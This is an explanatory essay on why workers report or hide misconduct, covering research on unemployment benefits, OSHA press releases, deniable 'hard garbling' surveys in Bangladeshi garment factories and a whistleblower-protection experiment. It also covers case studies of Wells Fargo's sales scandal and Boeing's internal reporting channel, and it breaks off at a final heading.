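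The unemployment rate provided another test, since dismissal costs more when jobs are scarce. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the share of charges with merit by 0.5% to 0.7% of its level, or by about 1% in an analysis that used only differences between states. Using the 1% estimate, the recession's rise in unemployment from 4.5% to 10% would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the share, far less than North Carolina's cut did. The effect was stronger in workplaces with more male managers.

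A recession also leaves companies with less money to fight charges, which could raise the share found to have merit without any change in who files. That doesn't explain the North Carolina result, because cutting benefits took no money from employers. The weak point in the North Carolina evidence is that the method has to assume the EEOC's local staff didn't start judging charges differently around 2013. A change like that would have produced much the same data.

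The total number of charges in North Carolina barely changed compared with the other states, though it should have fallen if a quarter of victims had stopped filing. Dahl and Knepper suggest that employers tolerate more harassment when they expect fewer victims to report it, and that some of this additional harassment leads to charges. By this account, someone who tracked only the number of charges would have missed both the rise in harassment and the fall in the reporting rate.

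This also makes their estimate of how many charges victims withheld less certain. After the cut, North Carolina's workers filed 778 charges, of which 192 had merit. Dahl and Knepper calculate that 307 more charges would bring the share with merit back down by 7 points, which implies that victims withheld 28.3% of the 1,085 charges they would otherwise have filed. They call this estimate conservative because it assumes that none of the missing charges had merit. But it also assumes that missing charges caused the entire 7-point rise, while Dahl and Knepper attribute some of it to worse harassment. The 28.3% could therefore be too high, though the rise is still evidence that victims withheld more charges after the cut.

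Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace", which people can make in private, support the idea that harassment grew. At the peak of the recession, searches were 150% above their January 2004 level. They rose and fell with unemployment, while charges hardly responded to it. But managers, students and journalists also search for this phrase, so searches are a loose measure of how many people are being harassed.

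Immigration enforcement is a harsher version of the same test, because undocumented workers who complain may risk deportation as well as their jobs. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), by Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson, found that Hispanic workers complained less about poor conditions after the arrival of Secure Communities, a US immigration enforcement programme, and that injury rates rose.

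Dahl and Knepper's work has been in circulation since 2021, and the *American Economic Review* published it in March 2026.

### What press releases added

Some workers stay silent because they don't know that a regulator takes complaints, or doubt that it will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, tested whether publicity changes this. OSHA generally issues a press release when an inspection leads to a penalty above a threshold, which has been $40,000 in most regions since 2009. The release names the company, describes the violations and often tells workers how to complain.

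Heese and Leonelli studied 554 OSHA press releases from 2003 to 2023 about penalties not far above the threshold. They compared each with inspections in the same state and industry, no more than a week earlier or later, in which the penalty fell below the threshold and OSHA issued no release. Companies in both groups had been inspected and fined, so any difference in later tips should come mainly from the publicity.

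Tips about other facilities in the same industry and county rose by about 15% for roughly six months after a press release, and then the effect disappeared. The increase was less than one additional tip per release, or about 400 altogether. OSHA carried out about 172 more inspections as a result, or 43 for every 100 additional tips. It normally inspects after about 29 of every 100 tips, so the additional tips don't seem to have been weaker than usual.

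The increase came mainly after releases that mentioned the complaints programme and after those that news outlets covered. It was also concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have more protection against retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that higher benefits, by contrast, raised complaints most where retaliation was more likely. The two results are compatible because higher benefits make retaliation less costly, which matters most to workers who expect it. Workers can learn from a press release where to complain and that complaints lead to fines, but this is little use to those too frightened to complain.

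Heese and Leonelli also credit the 554 releases with preventing 144 injuries. Their footnote gives the fall in injuries as 0.48%, but their calculation yields 144 only if the fall was 48%, from a base of about 300. Less than one additional tip per release is unlikely to have nearly halved injuries. Other employers probably fixed hazards after reading about the fine, as earlier research on OSHA's releases had found. If so, workers had fewer hazards to report, and the 15% increase in tips understates how much more willing they were to report them.

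### Which workers and which misconduct

All of these results are about external reports. A worker with less to lose might take a problem straight to the regulator instead of telling a manager first, so complaints to the regulator could rise even if no more workers were speaking up. Internal reports might respond to benefits differently, or not at all.

The complaints were also mostly about breaches of law, which an agency can confirm. Inspectors can see an unguarded machine, and the EEOC can decide whether a charge has merit. Both the evidence that the extra safety complaints were sound and the measure of harassment charges depend on such judgments. When an employee worries about something dangerous but legal, there may be no agency to judge whether the worry is justified.

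Unemployment benefits also compensate only for losing a job. They don't make up for other retaliation on OSHA's list, such as isolating or mocking a worker, blocking a promotion or interfering with future employment. If an employer says it fired a worker for cause, then to get benefits she has to prove to the unemployment office that the dismissal was wrongful.

Most importantly, unemployment benefits are capped. North Carolina's old maximum of $535 a week replaced more than half of a $1,000 weekly wage but would replace only 9% of a $6,000 one. Professionals who report fraud may lose a whole career, and staff at AI companies may lose equity worth more than their pay. Doubling a state's benefits might not change what these people report, even if they were keeping quiet about a lot of misconduct.

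## An experiment with deniable reports in Bangladeshi garment factories

Higher unemployment benefits reduce the harm that retaliation does to a worker, but her manager still knows whom to punish. Ordinary anonymous hotlines leave out the reporter's name, but the manager can often guess who spoke because few people knew about the problem. Economists have designed a method that can protect a worker even if her manager sees an answer with her name on it. In 2021, a research team tried it with garment workers in Bangladesh.

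### How acting on every report can silence people

Suppose a personnel department steps in whenever a worker complains that her supervisor is harassing her, and never otherwise. When it steps in, the supervisor knows without being told that she complained. He can therefore threaten to make her suffer if personnel ever calls him in. If she believes him, she stays silent, he never has to carry out the threat, and the harassment goes on. Because the department has received no complaints, it may think he is one of its better supervisors.

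Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, call this outcome "silent corruption". They model it as a game between an organisation, a manager who may misbehave, and a worker who observes the manager. In the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, they find that an organisation shuts down communication if it ties its response too closely to reports. In the reporting equation, the reporting rate drops towards zero where managers make the most credible threats, so a team with no complaints may have the most misconduct.

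Their remedy is to have the department sometimes step in when nobody has complained, so that a supervisor can't be sure a worker reported him. He could punish the worker anyway, but then he would sometimes punish workers who hadn't complained, and keeping quiet would no longer protect them.

### Recording some "no" answers as "yes"

One way to make reports deniable is to garble them. Workers answer a yes-or-no question about their supervisor, and the system records every "yes" as given but switches a random share of the "no" answers to "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the worker accused the supervisor.

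The organisation can still work out how many workers complained, because it knows how often the system switches an answer. If e is the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes", then:

true rate = (recorded rate − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose e is 20% and the system records a "yes" for 28% of workers. The true rate is (28 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 10%. In a group of 100 workers, 10 said yes and 90 said no, and the system switched 18 of the 90. Only 10 of the 28 recorded complaints are real, about 36%. (The "true rate" is the share of workers who said yes. Anyone who was harassed and still said no is missing from it.)

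Garbling lowers the harm a worker can expect from speaking up and raises the harm she can expect from staying silent. Suppose a supervisor who was certain that she had complained would do her 100 units of harm, and one who was 36% sure would do 36. If the system records answers as given and the supervisor sees them, she suffers 100 units of harm if she speaks up and none if she stays silent. With garbling, she suffers 36 if she speaks up and about 7 on average if she stays silent, because the system has a 20% chance of turning her "no" into a "yes". The extra harm from speaking up falls from 100 to about 29.

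This only works if supervisors understand the system too. A supervisor who takes every recorded "yes" at face value will punish all 28 workers, including the 18 who reported nothing.

Adding noise to sensitive answers goes back to a 1965 paper by Stanley Warner. In his method, a respondent secretly rolls a die and, for example, says yes on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth is, and answers honestly otherwise. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, argue that this suits a one-off survey better than a workplace. A frightened worker who rolls a 1 can say no anyway. If enough people do that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again, and the true rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the "yes" answers came from the die. Having the system switch some answers, which they call hard garbling, avoids this problem but requires workers to trust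 whoever runs the system.

Random switching also makes the estimates less precise. If the system switches each answer independently, the number of switched answers in a survey of 1,000 people will typically differ from the expected number by about 13, which moves the estimated rate by about 1.6 percentage points. That is far too much noise when the true rate may be only 2%. Boudreau and colleagues therefore fixed the number in advance, at two in every ten consecutive answers. However, a fixed number gives workers less protection if the data leak. In a team of ten with exactly two preset "yes" answers, anyone who sees three recorded complaints knows that at least one worker really complained, but not which one.

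### What the garment workers reported

The participating company is a clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. Its senior managers wanted feedback from workers to guide personnel policies, and let the researchers survey two plants. Outside working hours, interviewers telephoned workers from 112 production teams. They completed interviews with 2,245 people, or 63% of those they tried to recruit. Most of the others never answered the phone. About four in five respondents were women, while 93% of managers at the plants were men.

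Each worker heard a list of actions and said whether their line supervisor had done any of these to them against their will in the past year, without having to say which. There were separate lists for threats, physical harassment such as slapping or tripping, and sexual harassment, which ranged from sexual remarks to forced sexual favours.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three changes to the survey. The first was hard garbling with a 20% switching rate. The second was rapport-building, in which the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies. The third was to leave out the questions about the worker's production team and supervisor. The table gives the rates in the baseline group, which got none of these changes, and the estimated effect of each change in percentage points.

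| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: direct questions | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Effect of garbling | +4.5 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Effect of rapport-building | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Effect of not asking about team or supervisor | +1.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 |

Only the effects of garbling were clearly different from zero. Boudreau and colleagues found that it increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. The last two figures are imprecise because, of about 400 workers in the baseline group, only roughly six reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. The increase in percentage points is a safer guide, and is probably between 2 and 7 for both kinds of harassment.

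Garbling had a larger effect on men, raising their reports of threats by 12 points, compared with about 3 for women. Men's reports of sexual harassment also rose more than women's, but the study had too few men to rule out chance. Rapport-building may have made men less willing to report, perhaps because all the interviewers were women and the small talk made the men suspicious.

The garbling might have confused workers into saying yes more often, since the average respondent had less than seven years of schooling. Interviewers asked two questions to check that workers had understood, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When the researchers treated those workers as having said no, the effects shrank to just under 4 points but remained clear. Workers might also have responded to the script, which told them that the system made it safe to report, rather than to the garbling itself. To test this,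 the interviewers then asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just heard the garbling script were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that the script had not made them more open in general.

Boudreau and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter. They suggest a trial in which the system switches only 1 answer in 100, which would give the same reassurance with almost no deniability. A new trial, described in Boudreau's *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2026), compares different switching rates. It has a target of 5,377 workers in three to five factories that supply an international clothing company, and an end date of March 2026. The first study is still a working paper, which Boudreau lists as under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies*. It covers two plants of one company whose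 leaders had asked for the research.

### What the company's own channels had missed

The survey also gives a rare estimate of how often workers report harassment through internal channels. The researchers asked workers who had reported harassment in response to direct questions whether they had also told the company. Of those, 43% had reported threats through an internal channel, 52% physical harassment and 68% sexual harassment. A manager might think from these figures that the channels worked fairly well.

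But the workers willing to admit harassment to an interviewer were probably also the ones most willing to report it to the company. The company would have heard of threats from 3.7% of all workers, physical harassment from 1.0% and sexual harassment from 1.9%. With garbling, the estimated rates were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%, so the channels had picked up roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment and about a sixth of the physical harassment. Even those shares are probably too high, because some harassed workers will have said no despite the garbling.

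Publicising a channel may not close this gap. *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers*, a separate study by Boudreau, González-Torres and Chassang, describes training workers in 167 factories to use a helpline. Calls about non-urgent labour issues rose by 44%, but calls about urgent ones did not rise.

### How harassment was spread across teams

The formula also works for groups, so the researchers used it to estimate how many teams had at least one victim. They included only workers who had answered garbled questions and named their team, about seven per team.

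| Share of teams | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one victim | 72% | 25% | 40% |
| At least two victims | 11% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The victims were spread across many teams, whereas they would have been concentrated in a few if a few supervisors had been responsible for most of the harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that the company could not solve the problem by dismissing a handful of people. They suggested that it concentrate on changing how its existing managers behaved, according to *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

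They also conclude that victims are often isolated, since a team with one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second. They argue that companies will therefore miss most cases if they wait for two complainants before investigating.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the teams had 53 workers on average and the estimate uses only about seven of them. If 7.7% of a 53-person team had suffered sexual harassment, it would have about four victims, but a sample of seven would usually include one or none. So the figures support the finding that harassment was widespread, and they probably understate the share of teams affected. They are much weaker evidence about whether a victim had colleagues who could back her up.

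Waiting for several accusers has other risks. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence, and where the punishment is severe. In this model, if witnesses risk retaliation, their reports can become almost uninformative and offences frequent.

### What an employer can do with such reports

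Because of garbling, an employer cannot fairly punish someone on the basis of a single report. In the example with 28 recorded complaints, an employer who dismissed the supervisor named in each one would base 18 of the dismissals on randomly switched answers. The employer can still learn how common harassment is, whether it is rising and, with enough respondents, which plants or departments are worst.

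Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses to individual reports, such as sending the supervisor on a training course, reviewing him more thoroughly at the end of the year, or moving the worker to another team. These can still deter misconduct. If every recorded complaint leads to a training course, a supervisor has a 20% chance of being sent on one when a worker answers no and a 100% chance when the worker answers yes. Harassing a worker who will answer yes therefore makes the course five times as likely.

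Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, recommend first making reports vague enough that people are willing to complain, then increasing enforcement without making the reports more revealing. The garment experiment tested only the first step, and the next would be to make the consequences of a report more serious. In the experiment, a "yes" could change only a statistic that went to senior managers, so workers had little to gain by lying about a supervisor and supervisors had little reason to retaliate.

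Once reports have consequences, some workers may use them against innocent supervisors. The researchers looked for signs of this among workers with at least eight years of schooling, who are generally eligible for promotion to supervisor and might want to remove a rival. Garbling did not consistently affect their reporting more than other workers' reporting. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what ambitious workers would do if a complaint could block their supervisor's promotion.

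### Whether protection brings false claims

Legal protection raises the same worry, because poor performers may file complaints to make themselves harder to dismiss. Field data rarely show how often this happens because, unlike in a laboratory experiment, researchers don't know which claims are true.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had students at the University of Hamburg play for money in a game with four roles. The employer could gain 50 points by choosing an option that harmed a third party. The employee saw the employer's choice and decided whether to report it to a prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and an employer caught misbehaving paid a fine of 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would earn nothing instead of a wage of 40 points. Half of the employees were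 less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had reported anything.

In one version, employees had no protection, while in another, anyone who filed a report, true or false, was safe from dismissal for that round. Each version had 120 participants and 30 rounds per session.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reported real misconduct, less productive employees | 76% | 97% |
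| Reported real misconduct, more productive employees | 64% | 89% |
| Made a false report, less productive employees | 23% | 81% |
| Made a false report, more productive employees | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Prosecutor investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that stayed undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection brought more true reports and many more false ones. Prosecutors then investigated a smaller share of the reports they received, and a larger share of misconduct went undetected. Employers did not misbehave less. Among employers with more productive employees, the rate of misconduct rose from 42% to 56%, although the difference could be due to chance.

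The prosecutors had a good reason to be less responsive. Investigating raised their expected points only if the chance of misconduct was above two in three. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just above that threshold, but with protection only 58% were. A prosecutor who knew these odds and cared only about points would have stopped investigating protected reports. Those who carried on may have done so partly because an investigation also helped the third party.

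False claims don't fully explain why prosecutors left some reports uninvestigated. In a further version, employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed their report. False reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among more productive ones, while true reports stayed at 92% and 80%. The share of reports that were true rose to 76%, higher than without any protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. They may have become suspicious of protected whistleblowers in general and not noticed that the reports had become more reliable.

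A false claim has much the same effect as a switched answer in the garment survey, since both add unfounded complaints. But the researchers chose the switching rate, so they could subtract its effect. A prosecutor or compliance officer doesn't know what share of claims is false, so they can't easily recover the true rate of misconduct from the number of reports.

The percentages for false claims are almost certainly too high for real workplaces. Lying in the game carried no penalty, and it let a less productive employee keep a wage that she would otherwise almost always have lost. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that a real employee who makes a false claim may damage her career and her relationships with coworkers. The field evidence is also more encouraging, since the extra tips that followed OSHA's press releases led to inspections at least as often as ordinary tips did.

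The results also depended on the labour market in the game. When the researchers made replacements no more productive than the weaker employees, employers had less reason to dismiss anyone who kept quiet. Without protection, only about half of employees reported real misconduct, and about 5% made false reports. With protection, more than 90% reported real misconduct, but false reports rose to 61% among the less productive employees and 48% among the others. Prosecutors again became less responsive, but this time employers with less productive staff misbehaved less often, in 32% of cases instead of 50%.

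Protecting only those whose reports prove true may work less well in practice than in the laboratory, where it removed most of the false claims and kept most of the true ones. In the game, an investigation revealed the truth at once, but real whistleblowers may wait years for a verdict. Mechtenberg and colleagues give the example of Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse whose employer dismissed her after she truthfully reported its misconduct. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

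## Wells Fargo, where staff who called the hotline said they were fired

Prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment left some reports uninvestigated. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, investigated thousands of reports of sales misconduct and dismissed about 5,300 employees between January 2011 and March 2016. Yet the misconduct lasted from at least 2002 until 2016, and some employees who reported it said the bank fired them for doing so.

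Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the fullest account. Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the inquiry, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. But the board was partly examining itself. One of the four directors, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's risk committee, and the report describes him as the director who challenged managers most sharply. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to get at the root causes. Lawyers for Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the retail bank, also rejected the report's findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). Tolstedt had refused to be interviewed for the inquiry.

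The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020 is a check on the directors' account, because Wells Fargo admitted the facts it sets out. The bank paid $3 billion to settle with the department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and prosecutors agreed not to bring charges if it kept to the terms.

### Sales goals and the accounts they produced

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, set targets for the number of products its branches sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. Its leaders expected only about half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked districts every day, and some called their branches several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 earned $800. Employees whom investigators caught cheating mostly blamed the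 pressure to meet the goals and rarely mentioned bonuses.

Bankers opened accounts and ordered debit cards for customers who hadn't asked for them. Some sales counted only if the customer put money into the new account, so bankers moved money there from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. The accounting firm PwC later identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that might fit this description.

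### The path of a report

An employee who saw this happening could tell a manager or call the EthicsLine, the bank's hotline. The Internal Investigations unit examined the accused banker's conduct and decided whether the allegation was true. It could recommend dismissal but did not make the final decision. The retail bank's personnel staff handled dismissals, sometimes with employment lawyers who estimated the risk that the banker would sue. The bank's insurance also gave it a reason to dismiss bankers, because the policy did not cover future losses caused by employees known to have committed certain dishonest acts.

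Wells Fargo's directors had consultants count all the allegations of sales misconduct in the investigators' database, and the dismissals and resignations that followed. They gave no separate figure for hotline calls.

| Quarter | Allegations | Dismissals and resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 (peak) | 1,469 | 447 |
| First quarter of 2016 | 958 | 162 |

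The workforce also grew over this period, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak, and departures per employee quadrupled.

Most departments looked at cases one at a time. Personnel staff had a lot of information in their systems but no means of combining it. The lawyers mainly watched the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was low. All the sales cases over a year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. The internal auditors rated the bank's detection of sales misconduct "Effective" because it found violations and fired the people responsible. By that standard, a rise in dismissals was no cause for alarm. The board's audit committee received information about hotline reports, but in quarterly packs of 50 to 150 pages that grouped sales cases with embezzlement and expense fraud.

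Michael Bacon, who ran Internal Investigations, did send senior managers annual totals of the reports. In July 2012 he also warned the auditors about a spike in serious cases and a rise in hotline reports. They did not follow up, and one of them said he had assumed that Bacon was following up. The retail bank's risk officer told Bacon that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is".

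The bank had not reviewed the cases together to find their cause. When Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned, it found that most had admitted the misconduct and that many blamed sales pressure. The lawyers chose the files to include a large share of managers, so the proportions may not be typical. But a manager in Internal Investigations had reached the same conclusion in August 2004. He wrote that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. He recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after revising theirs. Tolstedt received a memo on the work of the group the manager belonged to, but it left out what he had reported.

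### Who knew the total, and when

| Date | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Chief auditor, an employment lawyer, retail personnel staff | Cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004 |
| February 2013 | Head of personnel | 935 people left over sales misconduct in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 |
| November 2013 | Chief executive | About 1% of retail staff lost their jobs this way each year |
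| February 2014 | Board | Sales practices were a "noteworthy" risk |
| May 2015 | Board's risk committee | 230 people had lost their jobs after one investigation |
| May 2016 | Board's audit committee | 1,327 people left in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Whole board | About 5,300 dismissals since January 2011 |

John Stumpf, the chief executive, welcomed the 1% figure because he took it to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure counted only people the bank had caught. If the bank caught one offender in five, 5% of staff would have been cheating each year. Staff turnover was also high, so a steady 1% a year meant that a much larger share of everyone who worked at the bank over the period lost their jobs over sales misconduct.

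The figure of 230 given to the risk committee was also misleading. It covered one investigation that began in Southern California, while the totals for the whole retail bank were 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee had asked for bank-wide numbers, and a draft of the presentation included the 1% figure, but managers took it out during a conference call. None of the participants the lawyers interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that the retail bank's risk officer, with Tolstedt's support, had argued the figure was unreliable, although Bacon's successor had defended the data.

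The two main documents differ on how much the retail bank's leaders understood. The directors wrote that the leaders failed to appreciate the link between the goals and the misconduct. But Wells Fargo admitted in the settlement that these leaders had known since as early as 2002 that staff were breaking the law, that the problem was growing and that the goals were causing it. They had learned this from investigators, regional managers and customers, and from regular complaints by junior staff.

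### What the dismissed callers alleged

The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that many employees said Wells Fargo had fired or disciplined them after they called the hotline about colleagues who opened unauthorised accounts. Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Ordered To Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4M In Lost Wages* (2017) reports that several sued the bank and that members of Congress urged the Department of Labor to look into the bank's conduct. The harm could continue after dismissal, since the bank had placed negative comments on some dismissed employees' records in a national database of bank workers, according to MPR News' *Wells Fargo will fight OSHA order to pay whistleblower $5.4 million* (2017).

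OSHA, which also handles retaliation complaints from employees of listed companies, ruled for two managers in 2017. One, who worked in the Los Angeles area, had good appraisals before he reported two bankers for suspected fraud to his superiors and the hotline. The bank gave him 90 days to find another post and dismissed him in 2010. OSHA found that his reports had contributed to the dismissal and ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate him and pay $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order and pointed out that he had worked in wealth management, not the retail bank.

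In the other case, OSHA (2017) found that Wells Fargo had dismissed a branch manager in Pomona, California, in September 2011 for reporting bankers who opened accounts without customers' knowledge. It ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500. Wells Fargo could have acted on her warning two years before the first newspaper article on the accounts. The order came almost six years after her dismissal.

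OSHA found that the bank punished at least two people who reported fraud, but its orders don't show how common this was. The directors' lawyers had looked for a pattern and had not found one by April 2017, though their review was unfinished. They had read ten case files and spoken to three of the 11 former employees they approached. The bank's outside employment lawyers had reviewed the files of 885 people, including employees who gave their names to the hotline between January 2011 and October 2016 and were disciplined within 12 months, and people who alleged retaliation in the press. They had concerns about eight of those files, and Shearman & Sterling was still checking those eight and ten others when the directors published their report.

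The 2020 settlement didn't resolve how Wells Fargo treated people who called the hotline, because the facts the bank admitted concern only its sales practices and its misleading of investors.

### What the signals showed at the time

Wells Fargo did not publicly confirm the scale of the misconduct until it settled with regulators in September 2016. Before that, outsiders had little evidence besides the *Los Angeles Times* articles of October and December 2013, an online petition in which employees criticised the sales pressure, and a lawsuit that the Los Angeles City Attorney filed in May 2015. A careful reader could have concluded from these that the pressure was producing false accounts in Los Angeles, but not that the problem was nationwide.

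The figures the bank liked to cite were reassuring, partly because the misconduct distorted them. Stumpf relied on good customer surveys, but some bankers had entered false phone numbers to stop the survey callers from reaching customers. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. Investors watched the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Removing all the suspect accounts PwC identified would have lowered this average by at most 0.04 in any quarter, so even a sceptical analyst would have struggled to detect the accounts from it.

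Staff turnover was also a weak signal. It reached 41% in the year to October 2012, but the retail bank's leaders compared it with turnover at shops, which was higher. In 2010, the bank's turnover was only four or five percentage points higher than at other financial companies, both for tellers (33% against 28%) and for personal bankers (27% against 23%).

A director or regulator with access to the bank's internal data could have learned much more. Besides the count of allegations, the bank tracked the share of new accounts into which customers put money, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers leave accounts empty for innocent reasons, but a steady fall over the same years as a rise in allegations points to more misconduct. The outcomes of the investigations pointed the same way. Departures were equal to about 21% of allegations in the second quarter of 2007 and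 30% at the peak, so the extra allegations don't seem to have been weaker than the earlier ones. (Stricter punishment could also have raised that share.)

These measures also help interpret the fall in allegations after 2013. In April 2015, Tolstedt told the risk committee that hotline allegations about sales had dropped by 10% in 2014. She was probably right that misconduct was declining, since fewer new accounts looked like simulated funding and customers were putting money into a growing share of new accounts. Without that evidence, the drop could have meant that staff were more afraid to call. The retail bank had also paused its own monitoring in late 2013, which would have reduced the number of other allegations. Misconduct was still far more common than the committee knew.

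Many managers thought of "gaming" as staff cheating the bank out of bonuses, partly because they remembered a 2002 case in Colorado that they believed was mainly about false referral credits. Until 2015, they did not recognise that simulated funding could cost customers money in fees. But from 2008 the investigators' database had a separate category for products sold without the customer's consent, which made up 39% of all allegations over the next eight years. The bank could have seen how common these allegations were at the time by breaking down the total by category.

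Dismissals soon after a hotline call might have been the most useful warning sign, but a raw count of them is hard to interpret. At least 30% of the workforce left every year, so many callers would have left within 12 months anyway. Suppose that 10,000 employees had given the hotline their names. The 885 disciplinary cases would then be about 9% of them, and interpreting that figure would require knowing whether the rate among similar colleagues who had never called was 9% or 3%. The directors published neither the number of named callers nor a rate for other staff.

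The lawyers went through the files one by one, much as the bank had done with the original reports. A single file seldom proves retaliation, because a manager who wants to punish a caller is unlikely to write that down and, in a branch with unreachable sales goals, can usually find another reason. The review of callers also left out anonymous callers whose managers guessed who they were. A better test would have compared named callers with colleagues in the same branches who had similar appraisals but had not called. Only the bank had the records to do this.

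## Boeing's attempt to get engineers and mechanics to speak up

Reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, more than tripled in 2024. The company presents the increase as progress and attributes it to rising trust. By contrast, Wells Fargo's directors heard in 2015 that hotline allegations had fallen, which sounded like progress.

Boeing employees who speak up often raise a different kind of problem than the bankers did. An engineer may doubt that a design is safe, or a mechanic may think a job was rushed, even though neither has seen anyone break a rule. These concerns are partly matters of judgment, and checking them can delay a delivery.

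### Warnings before the 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that Boeing staff had raised some of the crucial questions years before the crashes. In 2015, for example, an engineer asked in an email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

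The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers, and Boeing pays the salaries of more than 1,000 "unit members" who approve designs and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Among respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

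Fear of speaking up doesn't explain every failure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were under too much schedule pressure. Production continued. The committee's account of the crashes centres on the software's design and certification, so Pierson had not predicted them. But his blunt warning to someone with the power to act on it changed little.

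In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to make manufacturers run a safety management system, a structured process for finding hazards, partly through staff reports, and controlling them. US law also now defines interference with company employees who do certification work for the FAA. Interference includes harassing or threatening them to influence their decisions. Section 103 of the Act required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

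### What the expert panel heard

The panel had 24 members: two from NASA, five from the FAA, six from unions, four from airlines, four from other companies with delegated powers, two independent engineers and a lawyer. They met from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Their findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

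Boeing launched Speak Up in 2019 as a central, confidential channel for concerns about safety, quality and ethics. Four years later, many staff still avoided it. Interviewees distrusted its anonymity, didn't know which reporting system to use for which problem, and preferred to tell their managers.

Reporting to a manager carried its own risk. The panel learned that managers who decided on appraisals, pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including those from their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report. Managers also did not consistently enter the concerns they heard into the safety management system, so the panel couldn't confirm that those concerns were systematically recorded and resolved.

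Boeing had moved unit members into a separate reporting structure to protect their independence. The panel thought this was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work first. Some unit members described changes in their leaders' behaviour and unrequested changes in their assignments.

The panel found that Boeing gave little attention to what happened after a report. The company did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports, and staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that the new safety programmes would last. Boeing's slogan at the time was "Seek, Speak & Listen", and the panel saw plenty of effort on speaking but little or none on seeking or listening. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus that executives earned for 2022.

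The panel does not say how many interviewees held each view, so readers can't calculate a reporting rate from its findings. Two panel members came from unions that represent Boeing staff, and some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. These influences could have pushed the answers in opposite directions. The finding about managers' dual role is more reliable, because it concerns how Boeing organised its investigations rather than how people felt.

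### Fear and futility

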